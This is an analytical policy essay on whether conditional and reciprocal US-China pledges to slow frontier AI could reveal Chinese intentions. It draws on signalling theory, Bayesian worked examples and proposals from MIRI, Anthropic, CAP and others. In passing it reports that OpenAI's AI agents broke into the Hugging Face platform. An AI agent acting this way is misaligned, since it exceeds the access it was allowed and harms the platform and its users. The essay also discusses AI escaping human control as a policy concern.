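# Conditional and reciprocal frontier AI pledges as tests of Chinese intentions

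## What conditional and reciprocal AI pledges are

The United States and China are the two leading powers in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Some people who fear the consequences of that work want both countries to slow it down. Each government can say it would slow down if the other did, but neither knows whether the other means it. A government that slows down because it believed a false promise gives its rival time to catch up or pull ahead.

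Conditional and reciprocal pledges are ways to offer restraint to a competitor without simply trusting it. President Trump described the difficulty of such restraint after his visit to Beijing in May 2026. He told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping had talked about guardrails for AI, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing" (transcribed in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

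### Two ways to offer restraint

A conditional pledge is a promise of restraint that takes effect only once the other side accepts matching restraint. The United States could announce, for example, that American companies will not train any model with more than a stated amount of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), starting on the day China adopts the same rule. Until then, American companies carry on as before, so the United States gives up almost nothing if China ignores the pledge.

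Most of the difficulty in drafting such a pledge is defining "accepted". Drafters have to decide whether a speech in Beijing is enough, or whether to require a published regulation, or even a regulation with inspectors in the data centres. A low threshold could let a few sentences from a Chinese spokesperson trigger real restraint in California. But if the threshold is very high, the pledge may never take effect, and the Chinese government could reasonably suspect that it was never meant to.

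A first step is a limited act of restraint that one side announces in advance, with an invitation to respond in kind, and takes without waiting for a response. Washington might announce that for ninety days the largest American developers will start no training run bigger than those they have already finished, and invite Beijing to announce something comparable. American officials would then review what China had done and extend, widen or drop the limit. If China had done nothing, the United States would have lost up to about ninety days of its lead, which here means the time China would need to reach the present US level of frontier AI capability. The psychologist Charles Osgood based a Cold War strategy on planned series of such steps, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

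Both kinds of pledge differ from a treaty, in which the two governments agree on a text, with its definitions, limits and inspections, before either has to stop doing anything. Negotiating that text settles many questions that a pledge leaves open, but both sides have to want the negotiation. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported. A pledge is quicker than a treaty because it needs no prior negotiation, but it is also easier to abandon because the government that made it can withdraw it with another announcement.

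Unconditional safety measures are those a government takes whatever the other side does. One example is a legal duty on AI companies to report serious incidents, which could benefit either country even if the other had no such duty. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA (Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster) that both countries would need this duty at home before they could warn each other about incidents. An outright pause can also be unconditional. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", and she attached no condition about China in the remarks quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

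The same act can belong to either category, depending on whether anyone asked the other side to respond. Suppose an American company delays a model for safety reasons and China does nothing. This isn't evidence of Chinese bad faith, since nobody asked China for anything. Officials who later describe the delay as a first step that China failed to answer would be misreading their own record.

### Three meanings of "Chinese intentions"

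An offer of either kind can also serve as a test, because Beijing's response is evidence about what it wants. But "Chinese intentions" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one may be of very little use in judging the others.

One is fear of catastrophic AI risk, meaning a belief among Chinese leaders that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone kill on a very large scale. Some evidence suggests that concern is growing. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued that the two countries were converging on the importance of AI safety (肖, 2026). For China, she cited recent public remarks by the heads of the AI companies DeepSeek and Zhipu about human-level general-purpose AI and safety evaluation. Those remarks are decent evidence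 about the two companies but weaker evidence about the people who would decide on a national slowdown.

Another is willingness to keep a bargain. A sincere counterpart is a government that would keep to agreed restraint as long as the other side did. An insincere counterpart would accept restraint in words and continue in secret, or use the other side's restraint to catch up. (A government that complies only because inspectors would catch it falls somewhere between the two.)

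The last is willingness to bargain over AI now, with the current US administration. It depends at least as much on timing and the rest of the US-China relationship as on AI.

A government can have any one of these without the other two. For example, leaders in Beijing might fear that a badly built AI system could escape control, and think American companies are the most likely to build one. They could conclude that the safest course is for China to build advanced AI first. Such leaders would see an American proposal as a scheme to keep China in second place, refuse to discuss it, and cheat if they were forced to sign.

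A government could also reliably observe a limit even if it thought the talk of catastrophe was overblown. It might do so because it valued its reputation or because the deal brought it something else, such as looser export controls (the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China). The same government might still not want a deal this year. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said China remains close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. A country that expects to catch up has a reason to delay negotiating until it does.

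The remaining case is perhaps the easiest to imagine: a government that wants to bargain now but has neither of the other two qualities. Geopolitechs judged that Beijing treated the first AI talks largely as part of a wider effort to steady relations with Washington, as it had treated climate talks. It noted that a regional department of the Foreign Ministry led the talks, rather than the agencies that usually handle technical AI governance. A second motive is to prevent further export controls on chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". A government with those motives could negotiate promptly and agree to a good deal without particularly fearing AI or planning to comply.

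So a Chinese refusal of an American offer is evidence against the third kind of willingness, but it provides little evidence about the other two. A quick acceptance also provides little evidence about those two.

### The official record, 2024 to 2026

Officials from the two countries have talked about AI since 2024, with a long gap in the middle.

- 14 May 2024, Geneva. The two governments held their first talks on AI, which Presidents Biden and Xi had set in motion in San Francisco the previous November. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, reported that the American side complained of misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side protested at US "restrictions and pressure". There was no joint statement. The governments later agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental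 dialogue*, but 肖 wrote in September 2026 that two years had passed without a formal dialogue. The leaders did affirm in Lima, in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

- May 2026, Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim, a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, in remarks that appear in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

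- September 2026, Washington. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed, in talks just before the leaders' summit, on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and US will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months"). The White House then published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue, a next meeting by November and the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text keeps "AI".

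- 10 November 2026, New York. Bessent set out the purpose of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes him at some length: he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to set up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents.

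- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met around the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), the account from China's state news agency, give AI one sentence of Xi's remarks: the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

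The September agreement called for another session of the dialogue in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"), from the Taiwanese news group UDN, gave 27 November as the confirmed date and described the September talks between Bessent and He as the first session. Other accounts do not fit this well. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would take place, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to "the competent department" rather than saying the meeting had already happened, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the first meeting of the China-US AI dialogue mechanism take place?"). Mint reported that Bessent expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen during Trump's trip, which ended a week before the 27th. It remains unconfirmed whether officials met on 27 November and, if they did, what they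 agreed.

The leaders' own meeting produced something that sounds closer to a bargain. On 20 November Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. A day earlier he had told NBC that both leaders thought some minimal limits would be a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張, in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* ("Trump: discussed AI with President Xi, both agree some limits are good"). VOA quoted him as saying at the same summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. One can reconcile these statements,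 since a deal between two governments is not global regulation, but they give Chinese officials little indication of what Trump would accept.

Nothing in this record commits either government to slow the development of AI. Both could hold every scheduled meeting, answer every call on the incident channel and share information on testing while training new models as fast as their chips allow. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), drawing on CNBC's coverage of the New York speech, described the dialogue as involving no commitment to slow development. That is consistent with Bessent's statement after Shenzhen, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

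In September, he had been asked about a case in which AI agents from the American company OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. He answered that the laboratories were responsible for their own conduct and could slow their research at any time, according to 信報財經新聞. On that view, the companies decide the pace of American AI. A conditional pledge would require Washington to take over that decision, at least enough to be able to promise Beijing that the companies would comply.

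## When China's answer can reveal its intentions

An American offer can test China's intentions only if a sincere government in Beijing would answer it differently from an insincere one. Both kinds of government can announce that they favour AI safety, and both have reasons to, so Washington cannot use the announcement to tell them apart. Signalling theory, which economists and political scientists use to study what observers can learn from behaviour, explains which responses would distinguish them.

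### Why a signal has to cost something

An employer learns nothing when job applicants say they work hard, since lazy applicants say it too. High grades are more informative, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on cooperation among people and machines, gives them as the standard example of a costly signal. They are informative because they take more effort from a student who dislikes studying. If the exam were equally unpleasant for everyone, a high grade would mostly show who wanted the job badly, and a lazy applicant might want it as badly as anyone.

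Most government statements are what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by making them. Leaving part of a national computing programme idle is expensive and slows a government's progress. A sincere government gets the mutual restraint it wanted in return, while an insincere one loses progress that it meant to use against its rival.

A separating offer is one that sincere and insincere governments would answer differently. In pooling, both give the same answer, so their answer reveals nothing about their intentions. Few real offers would produce perfect separation or perfect pooling. To be useful, an offer only has to attract sincere governments noticeably more often than insincere ones.

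Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied signalling theory to AI companies and asked how easily a company could send a signal without doing what it stands for. Companies can send some signals without changing much, but signals that require major changes may be incompatible with staying in business. Governments face a similar problem. Almost any government would sign a list of safety principles, but even among sincere governments, almost none would halve their national compute.

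### How large a first step has to be

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) worked out when a step can be risky enough that an untrustworthy state would not take it, but safe enough that a trustworthy but wary one would. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His trustworthy and untrustworthy states correspond closely to sincere and insincere counterparts.

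Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give the model numerical payoffs. Two governments choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A sincere government gets 2 points if both cooperate, 1 if it defects against a cooperator, 0 if both defect and −1 if it cooperates alone. An insincere government gets 2 points for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual cooperation, with the other payoffs unchanged. Each government knows its own preferences but not the other's, so it assigns a probability, *t*, to the other being sincere. Kydd calls this probability trust.

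In a single round, an insincere government always defects. A sincere one therefore expects 2*t* − (1 − *t*) points from cooperating and *t* points from defecting, so cooperating is worthwhile only if *t* is at least one half. Two sincere governments that each saw a 40% chance that the other was sincere would both defect, and each might think the other's defection confirmed its doubts.

Kydd's way out is to play twice. Let α be the stakes in the first round as a multiple of the stakes in the second. Each government sees what the other did in the first round, and a sincere one cooperates in the second only if both cooperated in the first. An insincere government can then do one of two things:

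- It can defect at once. It expects 2α*t* points in the first round and nothing in the second, because its partner no longer trusts it.
- It can pretend. It expects α(2*t* − 1) points in the first round and 2*t* in the second, when it defects against any partner it has fooled.

An insincere government expects more points from defecting at once when α is greater than 2*t*. A sincere government expects α(3*t* − 1) + 2*t* points if it starts by cooperating and α*t* if it starts by defecting. When trust is below one half, it therefore starts by cooperating as long as α is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). When α is between these two limits, only a sincere government starts by cooperating, so the first move reveals whether the government is sincere.

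With trust at one third, the limits are about 0.67 and 2, which is a wide range. Kydd, quoted by Yoder and Haynes, concluded that sincere states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", and the formula supports this, since the upper limit always exceeds the lower one. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. With trust at 10%, the limits are 0.2 and 0.25, so American and Chinese negotiators would have to find a first step worth between a fifth and a quarter of the agreement they hoped to reach later. It's hard to believe that anyone could value AI agreements that precisely.

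A first step can also be too small to reveal intentions. If it is trivial compared with the later agreement, an insincere government will take it just to keep that agreement within reach. Sincere and insincere governments alike would probably accept a thirty-day limit on training runs if it were presented as the opening to a ten-year limit.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory at Purdue University. Their 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, were randomly assigned preferences and played for small sums of money. As the model predicts, cooperating in the first round was a stronger sign of sincerity when that round's stakes were higher. Sincere players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first-round stakes were a fifth of the second-round stakes, and nearly 85% when they were double. But at double the stakes, most sincere players would not risk cooperating.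 Pairs of sincere players did best at intermediate stakes, as the model also predicts.

Even so, they did much worse than the model predicts. Their best rate of second-round cooperation was just over 40% across all levels of trust, and 54% when each player had a two-in-three chance of being sincere. When that chance was one in three, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Part of the reason was that players were too pessimistic. Among sincere players who would have gained by cooperating in the first round, those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

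Undergraduates playing for a dollar are very different from the Politburo, and Yoder and Haynes allow that policymakers might follow the model more closely. But they might not. In his textbook *International Relations Theory*, Kydd calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", though perhaps close enough in some contexts. If governments resemble the students at all, a sincere China would often refuse even a well-designed offer.

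### How far an answer should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose, for illustration, that American officials think China is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that they make a demanding offer which 40% of sincere governments and 10% of insincere ones would match. Out of a hundred governments in China's position, twenty of the fifty sincere ones and five of the fifty insincere ones would match. Twenty of the twenty-five that match are sincere, so a match raises the estimated probability that China is sincere from 50% to 80%. Thirty of the seventy-five that refuse are sincere, so a refusal lowers it only to 40%.

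Now suppose the officials offer a vague pledge to develop AI responsibly, which 60% of sincere governments and 50% of insincere ones would match. Then 30 of the 55 matches come from sincere governments, so a match raises the estimate only to about 55%. The table repeats the calculation for officials who start out more suspicious.

| Offer | Estimate before the answer | After a match | After a refusal |
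|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Demanding | 20% | 50% | 14% |
| Vague | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Vague | 20% | 23% | 17% |

The rarer answer changes the estimate more. That answer is a match for the demanding offer and a refusal for the vague one, which slightly more than half of governments would match. Weighted by how often they occur, the two changes cancel out. With the demanding offer, a 25% chance that the estimate rises to 80% and a 75% chance that it falls to 40% average out to the 50% that the officials started with. An official who would trust China more after a match must therefore trust it at least slightly less after a refusal. If an official insists beforehand that a refusal would prove nothing, they must also accept that a match would prove nothing.

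Washington would learn more from a match to the demanding offer, but a match would be less likely. Thirty of the fifty sincere governments turn that offer down.

The 80% also depends heavily on the assumption that only 10% of insincere governments would match. If 30% would, a match raises the estimate only to 57%. Officials would have to guess at such figures, but they can make the guess less arbitrary by working out what a government would gain by cheating.

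### When an insincere government would match

An insincere government matches a pledge when its gain from continuing in secret until detection exceeds the cost of pretending plus the expected penalty. In symbols, it matches when

*gT* > *c* + *pF*

where *g* is its gain per month, *T* is the detection time in months (the time between the start of a violation and the other side's discovery of it), *c* is the cost of pretending, *p* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is the size of that penalty.

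China's monthly gain from falsely matching a conditional pledge, *g*, has to be measured against refusing it. If China refuses, both it and the United States carry on openly. If China matches falsely, it carries on in secret while American companies hold back.

Suppose, for illustration, that cheating gains a government 1 unit a month until it is detected after twelve months, that pretending to comply loses it 3 units, and that it has a one-in-two chance of a 10-unit penalty. A government that plans to cheat gains 12 units and expects to lose 8, so it matches the pledge. If inspections or chip tracking cut the detection time to six months, it gains only 6 units and still expects to lose 8, so it refuses. Only a government that intends to comply now matches the pledge, whereas both kinds would have matched the same wording when detection took twelve months.

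A short pledge also reduces the gain from cheating, because a government can exploit a ninety-day limit for ninety days at most. The lower limit in Kydd's model still matters, however, because a government that expects a larger agreement to follow may keep the short pledge faithfully to get a chance to cheat on the larger one.

If the United States responds to cheating only by resuming training, the penalty is weaker than it may seem. The cheat faces the same competition it would have faced after refusing the pledge, but keeps whatever ground it gained in the meantime. A real penalty has to leave it worse off than if it had refused. Demanding more visible sacrifice also makes pretending less attractive, but it does the same to honest participation. A penalty for cheating deters a sincere government from joining only if that government fears a false accusation.

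### Which costs tell the two kinds apart

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examined signals sent in the opposite direction. They asked how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack before it gained the ability. Their "restraint" concerns the use of an overwhelming advantage, and it leaves out decisions to slow down. Their analysis of costs is still useful for pledges, with some adjustment. They distinguish four kinds:

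- A state pays sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later.
- It pays installment costs later, again whatever it does.
- It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a cost only if it breaks its promise, such as damage to its reputation.
- It pays reducible costs at the start and recovers them if it keeps its promise, as with a deposit.

In one formal model, sunk costs and installment costs cannot distinguish a restrained United States from an aggressive one. Both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one wants this more because it also expects to dominate its rivals afterwards. It will therefore accept any such cost that the restrained one would accept.

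That result depends on war being the alternative. If China turned down a pledge, it would go on competing, so an insincere Chinese government has less reason to accept a sunk cost in order to match the pledge falsely. Such a cost could then distinguish a sincere government from an insincere one, provided that the sincere government valued mutual restraint more than the insincere one valued the chance to cheat. This may hold for a modest limit on training runs. It becomes doubtful if leaders in Beijing believe that the winner of the AI competition will dominate permanently, since an insincere government would then accept almost any sunk cost for the chance to cheat.

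When a cost falls only on a state that breaks its promise, and is at least as large as the gain from exploitation, Patell and Guest find an equilibrium in which both kinds of state make the promise and keep it. The adversary still doesn't know which kind it is dealing with, but it is safe either way. This makes it hard to use one agreement as both a test and a deal. Heavy and reliable penalties could hold an insincere China to an agreement, but its willingness to sign would then be weak evidence of its intentions.

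A state's behaviour while it is weak may also be a poor guide to its behaviour once it is strong, and its leaders may change or change their minds. Patell and Guest call these the power shift and type shift problems. In their model, a threatened state refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained rival turns aggressive is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination. If the loss from war is a tenth of the loss from domination, the threatened state can tolerate up to a one-in-ten chance. If China matches an AI pledge while it is behind, that is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act once it had caught up, and Washington would have to reassess China's intentions as the US lead shrank.

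They add that a measure has little value as a signal if the country would have taken it anyway. Their example is research on making AI systems follow their developers' rules, which companies and governments already want for their own purposes. Chinese regulations that serve Beijing's domestic aims are weak evidence for the same reason, even if they are good regulations.

Because the gains from powerful AI may outweigh ordinary costs, Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, actions that make the feared conduct very difficult or impossible. A country might build only AI systems that lack certain dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. An adversary that was certain of this would no longer have reason to fear that conduct.

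They find several serious difficulties. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. An adversary would have to confirm both that the systems it knows about are harmless and that no others exist. A system that passed both checks might still help invent weapons or build a successor without the guarantee.

Patell and Guest's most concrete proposal for creating a large reducible cost is escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit might need to be enormous, since wealth that looks vast now could be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Patell and Guest accept that such mechanisms are far outside normal national security policy.

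They conclude that the United States would find it very hard to reassure an adversary that was sure of both American dominance and American hostility. They are more hopeful about adversaries that are unsure of both, which they consider the realistic case, because a modest increase in confidence might be enough.

### What Beijing can infer from a costless offer

Chinese officials have to judge American intentions in the same way. A conditional pledge that leaves the United States no worse off if China refuses is safe for a sincere American government to make, but an insincere one would be happy to make it too. It could blame China for the race if China refused, or look for ways to evade its own side of the bargain if China accepted.

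Suppose that officials in Beijing think there is a 30% chance that Washington is sincere, and that 80% of sincere American governments and 70% of insincere ones would make an offer that they lose nothing by making. Receiving the offer raises Beijing's estimate to about 33%. With the payoffs in Kydd's model, a sincere government cooperates in a single round only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other side is sincere, so a sincere China refuses. American officials then become more suspicious of China because it refused, even though both governments are sincere.

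The United States could have changed the outcome by making a concession first. If 40% of sincere American governments and 10% of insincere ones would do so, the concession raises Beijing's estimate of the probability that the United States is sincere from 30% to 63%, and a sincere China cooperates. But if China turns out to be insincere, the United States is worse off for having made the concession.

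In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one player can solve the dilemma by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player must then choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and so cooperates. An unconditional commitment fails because the other player can exploit it by defecting. On this reasoning, a conditional pledge should work even between two insincere governments that don't trust each other.

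The solution requires a commitment that responds to what the other player does. Until Washington detects a violation, it can respond only to China's announcement. The commitment must also be binding, and Dafoe and colleagues note that a conditional commitment is usually much harder to make unilaterally than an unconditional one. Courts enforce many everyday conditional commitments as contracts, but no court could enforce one between Washington and Beijing. Public opinion is a weak substitute. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

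Dafoe and colleagues do give one example of conditional commitments by separate governments, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. American states that join it agree to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have agreed to do the same. Congress could pass a similar AI law, which would limit training runs once a named agency certified that China was enforcing an equivalent limit. American companies would lose nothing while China refused. But passing the law would take political effort, and the president could no longer drop the promise at will. An insincere administration would be more reluctant to accept both, so officials in Beijing could learn more from such a law than from a speech. Without a commitment of this kind, they have good reason to doubt a promise from a government that leaves the pace of research to the laboratories,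 as Bessent did in September.

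## Whether to make an offer, and in what form

American officials and analysts disagree about whether to offer China any restraint on frontier AI. Some would offer nothing until the United States is further ahead. Others would promise restraint if China matches it, or would slow American companies first and then invite China to a mutual audit. Another group wants each country to improve its own safety practices without bargaining. These proposals differ greatly in how much of the American lead they put at risk. They also differ in how much a Chinese refusal would reveal about China's intentions, which in some cases is almost nothing.

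### Making no offer for now

At an event held by the news site Breitbart on 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the remark in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Bessent also warned that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. If falling behind would be that disastrous, even a small chance of Chinese cheating is a strong argument against slowing down.

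Taken literally, though, Bessent's remark is a reason not to pause alone. It counts against a conditional pledge only if he also believes that China would always refuse, or would accept and cheat. The Center for American Progress noticed this ambiguity and said that Chinese cooperation might or might not change his mind. His other statements suggest that it would not. In May he said that the two countries could hold good discussions on AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

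Chris McGuire, who led policy on US–China AI issues in the Biden White House, has a fuller argument for expecting bad faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May summit, he put China eight months behind. He argued that a government still hoping to close such a gap fears falling further behind more than it fears dangerous models, and sees safety talks as a way to get technology. He wrote that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He added that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that Chinese leaders have no comparable experience.

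McGuire wants an agreement eventually. Until then, he would hold talks only on safety and apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips. He estimates that this could widen the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. He thinks China would then have a reason to accept limits in exchange for modest limits on American AI, and would comply for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

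Critics doubt that the pressure would work for long. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Washington cannot keep computing power from China indefinitely, and that an advantage in compute is worth less than it looks because ten times the compute gives much less than ten times the performance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that an aggressive American approach could set off a conflict and undo progress towards a global safety framework. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the claim that China would keep going if the United States slowed down "complete BS". The public record contains no American offer that would have tested his prediction or Bessent's.

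Waiting also carries a risk that follows from McGuire's own figures. He writes that the hacking capability of AI models doubles every four months. A year of pressure before any offer would allow three doublings, an eightfold increase, with no agreement limiting the leading American models. He would presumably answer that China would not have kept an earlier agreement anyway. That is consistent, but it means accepting whatever risk American models create during the wait. And because China would be complying out of weakness after that pressure, its compliance would be a poor test of its intentions.

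### Offering restraint only if China matches it

The most demanding conditional proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI's researchers think that such AI, which would be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction.

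Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation) and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted compute. Members would also restrict research on better algorithms, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a company training at the limit could get a model that would have taken about 27 times as much compute at the start. Inspectors and chip tracking would check compliance.

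Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, and they argue that a halt limited to cautious countries would fail. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China halt which other countries ignored might gain a couple of years. They concede that their agreement gives up the American lead. Someone who shares their fears would consider this a small loss, because a lead in building something nobody can control is worth very little, but Bessent would consider it reason enough to reject the agreement.

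They also acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign. They propose having the text ready in case that changes, and starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. If China refused the full agreement, the United States would lose nothing but would learn very little, as with any very demanding offer. Acceptance would be much stronger evidence.

Companies have also made conditional offers. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their successors without human help. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Anthropic as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other leading developers did the same and outsiders could confirm it. Anthropic reasoned that rivals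 would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The other leading developers would presumably include Chinese companies near the frontier, so a refusal by one of them could release everyone else from pausing.

That position binds nobody. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* pointed out that Anthropic had stopped short of a unilateral pledge, and "we expect" is a prediction, which the company could revise without breaking its word. The condition also requires a way to verify a pause across the whole industry, which does not yet exist, so the offer cannot take effect and Anthropic gives up nothing by making it. Anthropic can reply that it has also called for the verification system, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing again in a September essay.

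In late July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build that system. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the government to support an international effort to develop them, as Fortune (2026) reported. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs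 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

If China declined to help develop such tools, the United States would lose only some time and research money. The refusal would be ambiguous, because a government that wanted a slowdown might still not want foreigners studying its data centres.

Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz of the Center for American Progress made a much lighter proposal before the September talks. American officials would brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face break-in, take questions, and then ask outright whether China was open to developing mechanisms for pacing AI. If it was, the two governments would work towards five things:

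- an emergency line for urgent safety concerns;
- a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require pacing, a phrase taken from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a declaration that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

None of this would require anyone to slow down. The three see "little downside" in asking, and they expect Beijing to respond out of self-interest. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten its rule. The Party probably thinks such an AI is most likely to come from an American laboratory. They would have the United States publish some alignment research even if China published none, since Chinese developers might use it to make their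 own models safer.

McGuire's experience of the Geneva talks suggests that Chinese officials would turn the conversation to chips. Conner, Murphy and Fritz expect this and want both sides to keep their complaints about chips and copied models from taking over the meeting. A more serious weakness of an offer is that Chinese officials could say "yes" without committing to anything, so Washington would learn more from what they did next, such as whether they proposed a definition or sent people who could discuss one. It would learn more from a flat "no" than from a "yes", because a flat "no" would be rarer, but mainly about whether Beijing wanted to bargain at that moment. The September talks produced an emergency line and plans for another meeting, but public accounts do not show whether American officials asked about pacing.

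### Slowing down at home, then offering mutual audits

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States slow down before making China an offer. The plan depends on a crisis, such as mass unemployment or AI-assisted terrorism, creating political pressure in Washington to slow American companies. The government would then offer China a reciprocal audit, in which each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies.

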